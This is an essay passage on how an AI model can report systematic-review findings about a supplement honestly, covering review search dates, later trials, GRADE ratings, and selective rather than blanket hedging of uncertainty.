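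The model should argue against the review only when the user can check its reason without relying on its judgment. For example, it can object that the reviewers stopped searching before this large trial came out, because the user can confirm that by comparing two dates. If its reason is that the six trials look convincing, she would have to rely on the judgment that the warnings put in doubt, so the model should present the trials themselves as evidence for her to look at.

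A useful answer about the supplement might read:

> The supplement probably has little or no effect on the illness. A review that searched for trials up to March 2025 reached this conclusion with moderate certainty. Six small trials reported a benefit. The reviewers included four of them but gave these less weight because participants knew what they were taking. The other two aren't in the review, and only their abstracts were available for this answer.

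This gives the review's conclusion and grade, describes the conflicting evidence, and identifies the part nobody has checked properly. It doesn't need a paragraph about how often language models make mistakes.

### Repeating an outdated review

A model that always repeats the latest review will sometimes repeat a conclusion that newer trials have made outdated. Even when the review's answer is still the more likely one, repeating it alone can seriously mislead the user. In the earlier example, a large positive trial published after the review raised the model's probability that the supplement worked from 18.5% to 41%. If the model reports only the review, the user will think the case against the supplement is much stronger than the model's estimate implies.

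The model should therefore give the date when the reviewers stopped searching. It should also mention any important later trial and say clearly that the review doesn't include it. The GRADE rating applies to the evidence that the reviewers assessed, so the model shouldn't write that there is "moderate certainty" about a conclusion it has changed because of the later trial. It also shouldn't make up a new rating, since the reviewers haven't assessed that trial.

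A model also shouldn't dismiss a review just because it is old. Most Cochrane conclusions remain stable, so a model that discounts every older review will often replace a good conclusion with its own weaker one. It should first look for later trials. If it finds none, it can report that its search found none, which is more accurate than reporting that none exist.

### Hedging without hiding the answer

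A model that adds "this may be wrong" to every answer doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. Suppose the model reports the review's verdict on each of the 10,000 questions from the earlier calculation. If it adds the caveat every time, a user who knows its record can be 81.5% confident in each verdict. If it adds the caveat only when its own synthesis disagrees with the review, she can be 91% confident in the verdicts without a caveat and 65% confident in those with one. The model is right equally often in both cases, but the selective caveats give her more information.

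Too much hedging can also change what an answer means. A cautious model might replace "probably has little or no effect" with "more research is needed", which makes it seem that no one knows whether the supplement works, when there is evidence against it. A reader might then keep taking it in the hope that it works, or even delay an effective treatment.

Too little hedging is just as misleading. DeVilling (*The Polite Liar*, 2025) points out that a model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still state every answer as plain fact. A user who sees only "the supplement doesn't work" can't know that the model assigns a 30% chance to that answer being wrong. DeVilling recommends plain statements when confidence is high, qualified ones when it is moderate, and answers that put the uncertainty first when it is low.

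The supplement answer involves two kinds of uncertainty, and a single "probably" may not show which one is meant. The reviewers are moderately certain about the supplement's effect, while the model may be unsure whether it has read the review correctly or missed anything newer. If the model has opened the review and checked the conclusion, it can repeat the reviewers' "probably" and cite them. If it has seen only a search result describing the review, it should say so separately, because the user can address that uncertainty by opening the review.

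Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research suggest that AI tools could use visual markers to show how certain a statement is and what supports it. A claim that reflects a consensus in good peer-reviewed research might have a different marker from one the model pieced together from blogs. For the supplement, one marker could show the review's grade and another that the model had added a trial the reviewers hadn't assessed.

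They also warn that detailed explanations can overwhelm people. Users may ignore a complicated explanation, or trust an answer more just because it comes with one. Marchal and colleagues recommend research into interfaces that let people open the evidence behind a claim when they want it. Such an interface could show the short answer about the supplement first, then let the user open the list of trials, the review's reasons for its grade and the searches the model ran.
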